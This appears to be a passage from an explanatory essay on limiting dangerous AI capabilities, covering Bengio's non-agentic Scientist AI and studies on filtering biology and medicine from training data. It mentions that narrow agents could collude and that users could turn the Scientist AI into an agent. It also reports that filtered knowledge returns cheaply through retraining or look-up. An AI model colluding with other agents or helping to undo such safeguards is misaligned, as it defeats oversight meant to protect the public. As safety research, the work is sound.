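Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world) to cause the kind of catastrophe that worries them, so removing any one of the three would prevent most of the danger. Their proposed Scientist AI would have plenty of intelligence but no goals and very few affordances. Confining a system to one field reduces its intelligence instead. They think a narrow agent might be safe enough to run a drug-discovery robot, for example, particularly if the agent could do nothing else, but they warn that narrow agents could still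 collude with one another.

The Scientist AI is a good answer to the selection argument because it changes the reward. Its training would reward accurate probabilities, so it would not be rewarded for acquiring a laboratory. However, it could not do all of a scientist's work. Bengio and colleagues also admit that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what someone should do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answers and reporting the results. They suggest using another copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, but say that laws and treaties would also be needed.

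### Removing one area of knowledge

The obvious way for a developer to limit what a system knows is to leave the unwanted material out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. The researchers trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

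The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed area when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues saw no overall loss of ability outside biology.

Neighbouring subjects are a harder test because they share so much material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to filter medicine out of a model's training data while keeping biology. They removed individual tokens (words and parts of words) rather than whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Its biology results fell slightly, and its results in other sciences did not noticeably change.

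Removing whole articles harmed neighbouring fields more. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller model on Wikipedia without its biology articles, which contained 3.7% of the text. The model became worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, but slightly better at general topics, because they made up more of its training. A stricter filter that also removed those three subjects suppressed biology more effectively, presumably because articles about them contain a good deal of biology, but it made the model even worse at the three subjects.

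Shilov and colleagues used a method that directs biology knowledge into a small, dedicated part of the network during training and then switches that part off. When performance on other subjects was equal, this method removed more biology knowledge than either filter did, but it used about 5% more computing.

All three studies removed one area of a model's knowledge and kept the rest, whereas confining a model to biology would mean removing almost everything except biology. The studies therefore show that a developer can remove a single area, but not how a model's work in biology would suffer if it knew only biology. The damage to medicine and chemistry suggests that most of the harm would come from losing neighbouring fields.

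Protein language models are already narrow, since they learn from protein sequences instead of text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained some on data that included viral proteins and others on data with those proteins filtered out. They measured the correlation between each model's ranking of mutations and laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

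Further training on the removed proteins restored the missing ability, bringing even the largest model back to the unfiltered level for less than $80 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues had found their models much more resistant to retraining than models with safeguards added after training, but had retrained them on only about 300 million tokens. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run would cost around $50 for someone who already had suitable data.

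### Why missing knowledge comes back easily

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, help explain why the knowledge is so easy to restore. They trained models to predict moves in chess games but withheld the training signal for replies to check, when a player must deal with an attack on the king. In those positions, the models gave about half their probability to moves that would have been legal if the king were safe. Among the legal replies, though, they ranked the move actually played first almost as often as a fully trained model did (64% versus 68% of the time). The models had learned a lot about good moves from the rest of the games and were mainly missing the rule about check.

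When Marosi and Antal restored the signal, the models learned the rule with less than 1% of the data that a new model needed, or up to 7.5% including a short warm-up period. As a control, they taught the same models an invented rule that was just as hard for a new model to learn. The invented rule took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real one, so the models weren't just fast learners in general.

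Their results also suggest why an imperfect filter can leave so much behind. If a filter keeps a fraction *f* of the examples of a skill, the odds that the model gets a position right are roughly

odds = *f* × (odds with all the examples) + (1 − *f*) × (odds with none)

for models that are equally good at everything else. Suppose the odds are 20 to 1 with all the examples and 1 to 1 with none. Keeping a tenth of them gives 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. The chance of a correct answer is then 74%, compared with 95% and 50%, so a tenth of the examples closes about half the gap. The formula worked well for replies to check and for the capitals of countries, but other skills needed adjustments.

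As models improve in general, those without the examples fall further behind models that have them, but need less data to catch up. Something similar happened with a whole subject when Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. The model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. It made up half the difference with 2.1% of the data that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

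A research system may not need retraining if it can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions together with a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. A developer who wants to limit a system's knowledge must therefore also restrict what it can search. That is a serious handicap for research, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that runs the model itself could keep the sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to users it trusts.
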